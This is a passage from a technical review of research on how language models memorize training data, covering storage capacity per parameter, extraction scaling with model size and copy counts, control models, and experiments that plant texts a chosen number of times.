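The formula fits datasets that fill between 2% and 51% of a model's capacity. A dataset that fills 10% of capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100. Doubling the model's size in the second case would reduce the number of passes to about 190.

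The lowest estimates come from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. The second sequence came up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits. Models can't predict every bit of most sequences, because they need roughly the first 17 bits to tell one of the 100,000 sequences from the rest. On this measure, models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter with one layer and about 1 with twelve.

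The 12-layer models processed about 51 million sequences in training, including 4.2 million exposures to the most common sequence and about 42 to the rarest. By the fitted law, a 12-layer model with a million parameters memorizes roughly the 10,000 most common sequences, the least common of which had about 420 exposures. The result of about 1 bit per parameter is therefore close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found at 100 exposures.

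In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could memorize a dataset perfectly. Their datasets held between 45 and 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", and they allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The necessary width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. According to their fitted curve, it rose from about 3 to just under 20 while the number of facts grew more than a thousandfold.

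The large apparent improvement over a fixed number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters one counts. Each person, place or relation had its own row in a lookup table, and the table grew with the dataset until it held 99% of all parameters. The largest dataset contained about 700,000 bits, and the model had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing the whole dataset in those parameters would require about 150 bits each, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. When every parameter is counted, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

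| Study | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 1 million steps | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | 16,000 steps | 3.04 |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
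| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random bits | unequal exposure | 0.5–1 |

Exposure cannot explain the whole spread. Basareh and colleagues allowed far more exposures than Allen-Zhu and Li but arrived at nearly the same figure. They also required perfect recall of every fact, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partly stored sequences. Tuning also affects the results. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width needed grew much faster with the number of facts. The good evidence for an effect of exposure comes from comparisons within a study, in which Allen-Zhu and Li or Tan and colleagues changed only the amount of training.

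A model can also fail to store a text because the text appeared too few times in training, even when the model has plenty of room. Tan and colleagues planted 36 random eight-digit numbers, each worth about 26.4 bits, in a set of training examples and trained an adapter on the set for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. It had room for all 36 numbers, which together carry fewer than 1,000 bits, since its 2.2 million parameters could hold over 2 million bits even at 1 bit each.

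### Later sequences need fewer exposures

The number of exposures a model needs to memorize a sequence also changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that rare sequences, which a model usually memorizes late in a run, needed fewer exposures than common ones. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The trend stopped below a certain frequency, which was lower in larger models.

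To check that this came from practice, they replaced the whole training set with new random sequences after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation. Guessing gets 90 of 100 bits right less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

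These were the model's best cases, though. It had trained only on 100-bit random sequences, which is unusual, and was tested on exactly that task. By the end of training, it had also forgotten the first set.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the improvement to the different roles of the model's attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers then process the result at each position. The researchers combined the attention layers from the end of training with the feed-forward layers from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the forgotten sequences better than chance. They concluded that the feed-forward layers store particular sequences, while the attention layers learn a reusable way to identify a sequence from its opening. Faloon's method for memorizing digits was similarly reusable.

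Models already trained on ordinary language also get better at memorizing with more training. Speicher and colleagues found that Pythia-1B needed 29 passes to predict 99% of its first random string of 26 letters, but only eight after it had memorized 15 others, though it partly forgot earlier strings along the way. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from different checkpoints and found that later checkpoints were more likely to memorize new sequences, even ones unlike their earlier training data.

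Huang and colleagues found that word-for-word memorization took a non-trivial amount of repetition, which is evidence against the idea that large models routinely memorize ordinary text from one exposure. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on how models change during training, notes that apparent cases of one-exposure memorization are often reconstructions of templates or frequent patterns. Reconstruction cannot explain the random-string result, but an auditor still has to rule it out for a natural passage.

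An auditor can therefore mistake an effect of timing for an effect of exposure frequency. Earlier training helps the model learn a text it sees late, and less training follows that could overwrite that text. Two texts with ten exposures each may differ in recall because one appeared later than the other.

### What a capacity figure says about one text

Suppose that a model has 8 billion parameters and stores 3.6 bits in each:

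8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

A common rough estimate is that compressed English takes one bit per character, so that capacity is enough for about 58,000 books of 500,000 characters each. Spread over a training corpus of 500 billion tokens, it is about 0.06 bits per token. A token of English averages about four characters and so needs about four bits, which means the model has room for roughly 1.4% of the corpus.

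Even 1.4% is probably too high. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from much smaller models and very high exposure, and a real model also needs capacity for grammar and general knowledge. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures, the share falls to 0.4%.

The calculation is good evidence that the model does not contain its whole corpus word for word, but it is not evidence that a particular novel is missing, because the model has room for tens of thousands of novels. The same total amount of memorized information could consist of a few texts in full or a little information about each of many.

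Which texts a model keeps depends partly on what else is in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text that made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful information than they had without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less than the junk-free models had after 100. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text, much like a website's name, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold without changing the model's size or the number of exposures.

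Distinctive content can have a similar effect. Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. One of the sequences a model memorized most strongly was in Japanese, a language that was rare in the training set. The model could reproduce the whole sequence from a single token.

Removing duplicates rules out extra copies as the cause of memorization, but not repeated passes over the data. The paper gives two sizes for the training set, 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) and 260,000 sequences. If the team kept the settings from the random-data runs, a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, the model processed each sequence about 31,000 times with the smaller set or 7,900 times with the larger. The Japanese sequence is therefore poor evidence that models memorize rare text after one or two exposures.

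The Japanese sequence stood out even though the others had about the same number of exposures, so exposure does not explain the difference. The result is better evidence that distinctiveness matters. A model trained mostly on English can predict much of a new English sentence from general patterns, but those patterns help little with Japanese, so the model has to store more of the sequence itself. The opening token is also a better cue when few other sequences contain it.

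## Scaling studies of text already repeated in the training data

Random strings have no structure, and models in storage experiments usually process each one far more often than they would an ordinary passage. To study ordinary text, researchers can take a trained model whose training corpus is public and use the text already repeated in it. They count how often each text occurs, group the texts by number of copies, and measure the extraction rate in each group. They can also measure the effect of model size by testing models of several sizes trained on the same corpus.

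The design is observational because researchers choose which texts to test but not which texts recur. Frequently repeated texts also tend to be unusual in other ways.

### How extraction grows with size and copies

Later studies followed the approach that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022 with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection that includes books, web pages and source code.

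"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" sampled sequences from the Pile by number of copies, because a random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text. The groups ran from 2 copies to about 900, and each covered a narrow range, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861. Each group had 1,000 sequences at each of ten lengths up to 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 500,000. A sequence counted as extracted if a model, prompted with all but the last 50 tokens, produced those 50 exactly under greedy decoding.

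The extraction rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies. It did the same with model size:

extraction rate ≈ constant + 19 percentage points × log₁₀(number of parameters)

A tenfold increase in model size adds 19 percentage points to the rate, and a doubling adds about 6. The line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only four models. Prompt length mattered as much as size. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's rate from 33% to 65%, so an auditor comparing models has to use the same prompts.

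The 19-point figure also depends on the sample, which the team deliberately filled with repeated text. In a uniform sample of the Pile, with prompts of about 950 tokens, the smallest model completed 4% of sequences and the largest 7%, a rise of about 2 points per tenfold increase in size. Applying the 19-point figure to a typical passage would exaggerate the effect of size about tenfold.

The test is also strict because it accepts only the continuation from the sampled text, even though an opening that recurs in the corpus can continue in several ways. Among sequences with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the Pile.

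### A control model that never processed the corpus

Larger models might complete more training text simply because they are better at predicting text of any kind. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40%.

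The texts, the prompts and the approximate model size are the same in both tests, but only GPT-Neo had trained on the Pile. In the notation of the schematic formula,

f(N, E, S) − f(N, 0, S) ≈ 40% − 6% = 34 percentage points

GPT-2's 6% completion rate estimates how often a model can complete a sequence from its structure alone, without having seen it in training. Most of the sequences that GPT-2 completed were number series, repeated tokens or common phrases. GPT-2 failed to complete at least 85% of the sequences that GPT-Neo completed. Larger GPT-2 models also did no better than smaller ones, so generally better prediction is a poor explanation for the steep rise in GPT-Neo's completions with model size.

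GPT-2 is not a perfect control. Both corpora came largely from the web, so GPT-2 was probably also trained on some of the most widespread passages, which would make 6% too high an estimate for structure. GPT-2 may also have been trained on less of some kinds of text in the Pile, such as source code, and so may predict new code less well than GPT-Neo would, which would make 6% too low. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a gap of 34 points.

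The gap is much smaller for typical text. On the uniform sample, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 2% of sequences, while the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7%. Structure could therefore account for more than a quarter of what the larger model completed, compared with about 15% in the sample full of repeated text.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A control model shows how much of the total recall can be explained by structure. Prashanth and colleagues instead sorted the recalled sequences into three groups: recitation (at least six copies in the training data), reconstruction (repeating or counting templates) and recollection (everything else).

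The team chose the cutoff of six by comparing how well the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted memorized and unmemorized sequences at each number of copies. The distributions for the two groups differed most at six copies and became nearly identical for heavily repeated text.

Recitation made up the majority at every model size, and much of it was licences, liturgy and standard website text. Reconstruction barely grew with size, which suggests that even the 70-million-parameter model had learned to continue simple templates. Recollection's share rose from 4.49% to 11.34%. Larger models recall more of every kind of text, but the biggest relative gain is in text that occurs only a few times.

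*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* reports a similar shift using broader categories. Code, mathematics and other strictly structured text made up about three-quarters of what Pythia models recalled at both 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, while the share of free prose rose from 5.5% to 8.6%. In OpenLLaMA models, the share of free prose rose from 21.9% at 3 billion parameters to 28.1% at 13 billion. These shares depend on how much of each kind of text the researchers sampled, but the direction is the same in both families.

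Prashanth and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which sequences Pythia would recall. Extra copies made recall more likely for sequences below the cutoff of six but made hardly any difference above it. In GPT-Neo, by contrast, recall rose steadily up to 900 copies. I doubt these results conflict, because the statistical model also took into account how well Pythia predicted each sequence, and repetition improves that prediction. Much of the effect of extra copies may therefore have been attributed to better prediction.

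The three categories sort texts by their properties, not by why the model memorized them. A software licence with a thousand copies in the training data counts as recitation even if the model could have predicted half of it from other licences.

### Structure matters most when copies are few

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) tested whether the effect of a text's structure on memorization depends on how many copies of the text are in the training data. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire is in three-dimensional space.

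To apply this to text, Arnold used the language model BERT to turn every token of a passage into a point, then compared each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the points fill d dimensions,

P(second distance > x × first distance) = x^(−d)

The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points at dimension 2, but for only one point in 512 at dimension 9, so the method can estimate the dimension d from the distances. A website's privacy policy came out at 2.08 and a travel writer's description of a lakeside town at 9.07, so low values tend to mean simple, formulaic text.

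Arnold took 150-token sequences from the GPT-Neo study and sorted them by copies and by dimension. The effect of dimension faded as copies increased:

| Copies in the corpus | Effect of higher dimension on extraction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | lower at every model size |
| 10 to 100 | somewhat lower in large models, slightly higher in small ones |
| 100 to 1,000 | almost none |

With enough repetition, a model can recall complicated text about as readily as simple text. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since simpler structure can't raise recall much further once a model recalls most of the sequences in a group. The curves are also rough because each point averages at most 40 sequences.

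More seriously, Arnold counted only exact copies. Privacy policies exist in many slightly different versions, so one with three exact copies may have had hundreds of near-duplicates in the corpus. The apparent effect of structure could partly reflect exposure that the count missed. Still, the GPT-Neo study found a similar pattern. The texts that its largest model recalled despite few copies tended to be easy to complete, and GPT-2 could match a larger share of the completions in the uniform sample.

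Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, reported that 79% of the sequences Pythia models had memorized were low in redundancy, meaning that little of each sequence could be predicted from the rest of it. That would suggest that models mostly memorize unpredictable text, the opposite of what Arnold found for rarely repeated sequences.

I would not rely much on this result, because it is unclear whether higher scores mean more or less predictable text. The published formula lacks a minus sign, so as printed it gives higher scores to less predictable text. It can also only produce values between 1 and 2, while the paper reports averages above 4. The abstract even concludes that more redundant content is more memorable. Zhang and colleagues also did not break their redundancy results down by number of copies, so the evidence that structure matters most at low copy counts comes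 mainly from Arnold's study.

The other main experiment altered the prompts by inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens. When nearly all the prompt tokens were replaced, the average score of memorized sequences fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for the others fell by 0.01. The difference is partly due to sequences that started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

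### Repeated texts are a special kind of text

Scaling studies compare texts that have many copies in the training data with different texts that have few. The two groups usually also differ in structure, because people copy licences, templates and famous lines far more often than ordinary paragraphs, so the curve relating memorization to the number of copies includes the effect of structure. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for passages the model could complete word for word, and many of them were licences and other boilerplate.

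The problem is easy to see in T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in deleted tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 recalled at least 6.2% of sequences with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196, a difference too large to be chance. The group with fewer copies was mostly whitespace, which is easy to predict. The team noticed only because recall fell as the number of copies rose. If the whitespace had been in the group with more copies, the curve would have looked normal and exaggerated the effect of repetition.

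### Exact counts miss exposure

Near-duplicates also add to exposure, but an exact count misses them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured their effect using planted sequences. A membership test reached an average AUC of 0.90 when a model had trained on ten exact copies of a sequence, 0.87 when four tokens were changed in the copies, and 0.68 when about a third of the tokens were changed. For a sequence the model had processed once, the average AUC was 0.59.

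How much a near-duplicate contributes may depend on model size. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the parameter updates that a document and an altered version of it would produce in training. The alterations included dropped words, odd capitalization, and translation into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, a document's update was often no closer to its translation's update than to an unrelated English document's. In more capable models, the document and its translation produced updates in similar directions.

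If that carries over to recall, a scaling study does not hold exposure fixed. The same corpus would contain more effective copies for a large model than for a small one, so some of the apparent effect of size would be an effect of repetition. But Kazdan and colleagues measured updates rather than extraction, and a French translation can't teach a model the exact wording of an English sentence. The concern is more plausible for lightly edited copies in the same language.

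Near-duplicates of training text can also contaminate the control sequences, which the model is assumed not to have seen. Morris and colleagues argue that once a deduplicated training set is large enough, prediction from general patterns explains all successful extraction. Cooper and colleagues object that neither this study nor the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the controls. If any remain, text the model reproduces from memory can be mistaken for prediction.

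The objection is strong because Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with their own controls. Twelve of their 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after OLMo 2's training cutoff contained older text. At the strictest setting, a training passage counted as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than every control passage. Removing the 12 controls raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

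### Larger models predict unseen text better

GPT-2's score on the Pile did not grow with size, but that does not hold for every model or measure. Cooper and colleagues tested whether three sizes of OLMo 2 could produce the next 50 tokens of the newer Wikipedia passages at all when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The share of unseen passages the model could continue this way rose from 6.4% to 10.4% as model size increased. A scaling curve without a control at each size would therefore count some of this improvement as memory.

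To correct for it, they set a separate threshold for each model so that only a chosen share of unseen passages, such as 1%, would score above it. They then measured the share of training passages above the threshold and subtracted the chosen share. This test used the model's full probabilities rather than only the top 40 tokens.

| OLMo 2 size | Unseen passages it could produce | Memorized, 1% threshold | Memorized, 0.1% threshold |
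|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 7.62% | 2.74% |
| 13 billion | 8.0% | 9.08% | 3.68% |
| 32 billion | 10.4% | 11.38% | 3.70% |

Memorization still rises with model size after the correction, which is better evidence of a capacity effect than a raw extraction curve. But at the stricter threshold, which counts only the clearest cases, the 32-billion-parameter model memorizes almost the same amount as the 13-billion-parameter model, despite being more than twice as large.

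### From an average to a single text

A scaling curve describes an average over many texts. Auditors can use it to forecast, for example, how much more training text a larger model in the same family would reproduce if it were trained on the same corpus and given the same prompts.

The forecast is much less reliable for a different model family. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* reports that memorization rates differ by up to 100-fold between families, from nearly 10% of sampled sequences for StarCoder, which trained only on code, to a small fraction of that for the first OLMo models. Carlini and colleagues even found that OPT with 66 billion parameters recalled less of the Pile than GPT-Neo with 125 million. Meta trained OPT on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, and the researchers could not tell whether careful data cleaning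 or the difference in content was responsible.

Even within one family, the curve does not explain why a model recalls a particular text. Suppose that each text has its own threshold, and that the model reproduces it only if the number of copies is at or above that threshold. Then, for texts with c copies,

extraction rate = share of those texts whose threshold is c or lower

If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the result is a straight line like the one for GPT-Neo. The same line would appear if every text became gradually more likely to be extracted with each added copy. Removing half the copies of a given text might end recall completely or change nothing under the threshold account, whereas under the gradual account it would make recall slightly less likely.

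Some individual texts do not follow the average trend. Carlini and colleagues found sequences with thousands of copies that the largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce, although many of its outputs differed only in unimportant characters. The model also reproduced some sequences that were rare in the corpus. A high copy count makes repetition a more likely explanation for recall, but it does not prove that repetition was the cause in a given case.

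An auditor can learn more by testing other models on the disputed text. Testing a model of similar size that was not trained on the text can show whether the text's structure is enough to explain the recall, and testing smaller models from the same family can show whether size mattered. These tests don't show whether the larger model would have recalled the text from fewer copies, because every model in the family was trained on the same number of copies.

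## Experiments that insert text a chosen number of times

Scaling studies cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kinds of text that people tend to copy. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which texts to repeat. They usually collect texts that are not in the corpus, randomly choose how many copies of each to insert, train a model on the modified corpus, and compare recall at each number of copies.

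### Why the copy counts should be random

Suppose a researcher has 600 short biographies and draws lots to give 100 of them no copies, 100 of them one copy, and so on up to 256 copies. Some biographies are easier to predict than others, but an easy one is as likely to end up with no copies as with 256. With enough texts, the groups have about the same average structure, so

average recall at c copies − average recall at 0 copies = average effect of inserting c copies

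The zero-copy group shows how well the model predicts texts like the planted ones when it has not trained on them. It is a better control than Wikipedia passages written after a model's training cutoff, because its texts come from the same source and period as the planted ones.

Random assignment does not help if the corpus already contains the texts. A biography with one planted copy might have 50 others on the web, so experimenters search the corpus for matches first. The method also gives only an average effect, not the number of copies a particular text needed to be memorized.

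### The Hubble models

*Hubble*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an experiment of this kind with eight models. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each combination of model size and corpus size has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose corpus differs only in the planted texts.

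The planted texts imitate material that causes copyright, privacy and testing problems. They include passages from public-domain books on Project Gutenberg, recent Wikipedia articles, biographies built from a template, court cases, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The team first removed 7,540 documents that matched a planted text. They then randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts, and used only some of these counts for smaller datasets. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not lower the models' scores on general tests. Each model made one pass over its data, so the number of copies of a text equals its number of exposures.

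Because one training run contains thousands of small experiments, the planted texts could interfere with one another. To check this, the team trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one kind of planted text (copyright texts, privacy texts or test questions). Each behaved much like the model trained on all three kinds.

### Model size, corpus size and timing

When both models were trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its recall became measurable with fewer copies. This is cleaner evidence that size affects recall than a scaling study can give, because the experimenters chose the copy counts. But a larger model also learns more from each exposure, so the result does not show that the smaller model ran out of capacity.

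By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled less on nearly every task when trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same planted texts and number of copies. *Hubble* calls this dilution. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one. To predict recall, an auditor therefore needs to know how much other text the model processed, as well as the text, the model size and the number of exposures.

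The paper concludes that recall depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. This goes slightly further than the comparison, which shows that recall differs even when the count is the same, but doesn't show that texts with the same relative frequency are recalled equally well.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found dilution in much smaller models, with 34 to 344 million parameters. They inserted copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, into the training data and then lengthened training with fresh text. The extra training lowered the loss on MATH for models trained with few or no copies, but raised it for models trained with many.

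Dilution could happen because the extra text takes up capacity or because it overwrites what the model learned from the planted text. Xu and colleagues found evidence for overwriting in their page-retrieval models, which learn to answer a search query with a code for a web page. Going from 8 million to 32 million pages reduced what the models retained about the first part of each code, but the reduction disappeared when the team compared only items with the same amount of training after them. The added pages did harm because they lengthened the training that followed each item, and apparently not because they took up capacity.

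Overwriting would also explain the timing results. *Hubble* describes six more 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, with the planted texts inserted only in one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, although earlier checkpoints showed that it had learned some and then forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model recalled more of them than a model trained on them throughout the run.

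*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in Pythia-1B happens early in training. This can be consistent with the Hubble results, because a text that recurs throughout the corpus can be learned early and refreshed later, while the texts Hubble inserted early never appeared again.

The team recommends that developers put sensitive text early in training and use larger corpora. Both steps can lower recall without removing any copies of the text, so weak recall is poor evidence that a developer cleaned its data.

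### Famous books and disagreeing measures

The contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B suggested that models recall famous books better. *Hubble* tested a version of this idea with Gutenberg books, using download counts to measure popularity. The team expected models to recall popular books better because other documents discuss them. When the books were inserted the same number of times, the 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models recalled the popular books slightly better.

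The team had removed documents that contained the planted passages, but not documents that only discussed the books. Fame may therefore increase memorization mainly through extra copies of a text's actual words. The evidence is limited because even a popular Gutenberg book attracts less online discussion than *Harry Potter*.

The number of copies needed to produce recall depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies were enough to lower the loss significantly, but extraction showed no difference until 16 copies. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the next table gives the AUC of a loss-based membership test, which tries to separate planted texts from the zero-copy group.

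| Copies | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Questions from MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Inserting a text once leaves almost nothing to identify it by, while inserting it 64 times makes identification nearly certain. At counts in between, detection depends on the kind of text. With 16 copies of each text, biographies are much easier to detect than book passages in the same model.

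Some measures fall as copies increase. Min-K%++, which averages over the least expected tokens in a text after adjusting for how uncertain the model was, did better than plain loss at low counts, but its AUC for the book passages dropped from 0.987 at 64 copies to 0.949 at 256. An auditor who assumed that a higher score always means more copies would rank those two groups in the wrong order.

Recall also depends on the prompt. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when prompted with the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when prompted with only the person's name.

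### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve usually has copies on a logarithmic horizontal axis and recall on the vertical one. Its height at zero copies (which needs a separate mark, since a logarithmic axis has no zero) shows how much structure alone can produce. The place where it starts to climb is the smallest exposure the measure can detect. To compare two models, it helps to find the number of copies at which each recalls half the texts, C₅₀:

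shift = C₅₀ of the smaller model ÷ C₅₀ of the larger model

A shift of 4 means 5 copies have about the same effect on the larger model as 20 have on the smaller one. On a logarithmic axis, the larger model's curve looks like the smaller model's curve moved to the left.

Larger models can memorize long book passages after fewer repetitions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens of web text and Gutenberg books. They inserted groups of 500 random book excerpts between 1 and 128 times, then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. No model exactly reproduced even the next 50 tokens of excerpts repeated fewer than eight times. After 32 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens of 46 excerpts without an error. After 128 repetitions,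 the 3-billion-parameter model did so for only three excerpts and the 1-billion-parameter model for none. By this very demanding measure, the 3-billion-parameter model needs more than four times as many repetitions to match the 8-billion-parameter model.

These prompts came from the very start of each excerpt, and the curve was much lower when they began further in.

Factors other than model size also affect the curve. In their November 2026 study, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus their 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. They then prompted each model with the text before a planted value and checked whether the output contained that value. The table shows the percentage recovered with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs.

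| Copies | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Recovery first reached half at 10 copies for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B and at 50 for Gemma-3-1B. With three passes over the data, these counts correspond to 30 and 150 exposures. Recovery never reached half for VaultGemma-1B. Linear interpolation between the tested counts on a logarithmic scale gives a C₅₀ of about 8 copies for Llama, 5 for Gemma-2 and 41 for Gemma-3.

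The four models differ in design, vocabulary and earlier training as well as size, so the lead of Gemma-2-2B, the largest, does not show an effect of size. There is a fivefold gap even between the two ordinary 1-billion-parameter models.

Training settings can matter even more. The runs in the table used the same learning rate and number of passes for every model. A separate audit used the settings that had given each model the best results on ordinary tasks. Recovery at ten copies rose from 1.1% to 93.6% for Gemma-3-1B and from zero to 95.8% for VaultGemma-1B, which went from last place to first. An auditor who borrows a curve from a published experiment therefore needs one from a similar model trained with similar settings.

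The team also tested two training methods meant to protect privacy. Clipping, which caps how strongly any one example can change the parameters, delayed recovery in Llama-3.2-1B, which did not reach half until 50 copies. In Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised recovery at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. Adding random noise to clipping prevented recovery in all 9,600 attempts across the four models, but it also lowered Llama's accuracy on a language-inference task from 81% with clipping alone to 47%.

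In the main experiment, each copy-count group contained different planted values, and the team does not describe assigning them at random. To check whether the groups' contents caused the trend, the team repeated the Gemma-2-2B run with the same 50 values at every count. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50.

This check also helps address whether each text has its own threshold or all texts gradually become more likely to be extracted, which scaling studies leave open. Across the repeated runs, 98% of the individual histories never went from recovered back to unrecovered as copies increased. That fits a threshold for each value, mostly between one and ten copies. But greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so a smoothly rising probability would look much the same. Either way, cutting copies from 50 to 20 would have protected almost none of these values,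 while cutting them from ten to one would have protected nearly all.

Membership test scores were poor predictors of which planted values the models would reveal. The team checked how well each score separated the recovered values from the others in the training data. Loss had an AUC of 0.691, and a method designed for fine-tuned models had an AUC of 0.544.

### What one exposure can do

A model sometimes appears to have memorized a text that, by exact count, occurs only once in its training data. In a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce, Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6%, which came up less than once in five million training examples. Of these, 54% followed templates whose variable details were usually already in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined frequent phrases. Checkpoints from before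 some of these sequences appeared in training could already produce them, so the model had not memorized those. An auditor with access to earlier checkpoints can run the same test.

The team then inserted new sequences once and trained the model for another 200 steps. They measured the longest correct continuation that the model produced from any of several prompts. With batches of 128 sequences, Pythia 6.9B's continuations peaked at an average of 12 tokens, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, compared with five for sequences whose tokens the team had shuffled. Larger batches shortened the continuations for unshuffled sequences, and Pythia's own training used batches of 1,024. Long word-for-word recall after one exposure is therefore very unlikely for models of this size, though the experiment provides little evidence about models many times larger.

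Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to models trained without the MATH test and used it to estimate the lowest loss that such models could reach with any amount of computing power. Almost every model with a single copy of MATH in its training data had a lower loss than that. They note that this may conflict with the conclusion of Huang and colleagues.

Three points help reconcile the two results. First, a model can predict a text better without being able to reproduce it. In the same experiment, the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to ten copies and jumped at around 100. Second, one copy of MATH was a large addition. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens and the smallest model trained on about 680 million, so one copy made up 0.2% of that model's data, more than twice the share of all the planted text in Hubble's smaller corpus. Third, all 5,000 problems went in together,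 so part of the fall in loss may come from learning how competition solutions are written. Testing similar problems that were never inserted would have shown how much.

Hubble had such a group, and one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of its tests in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect of a single exposure is measurable when averaged over many items. An auditor judging an individual item in the larger-corpus model could hardly do better than guess, because the AUC was about 0.53.

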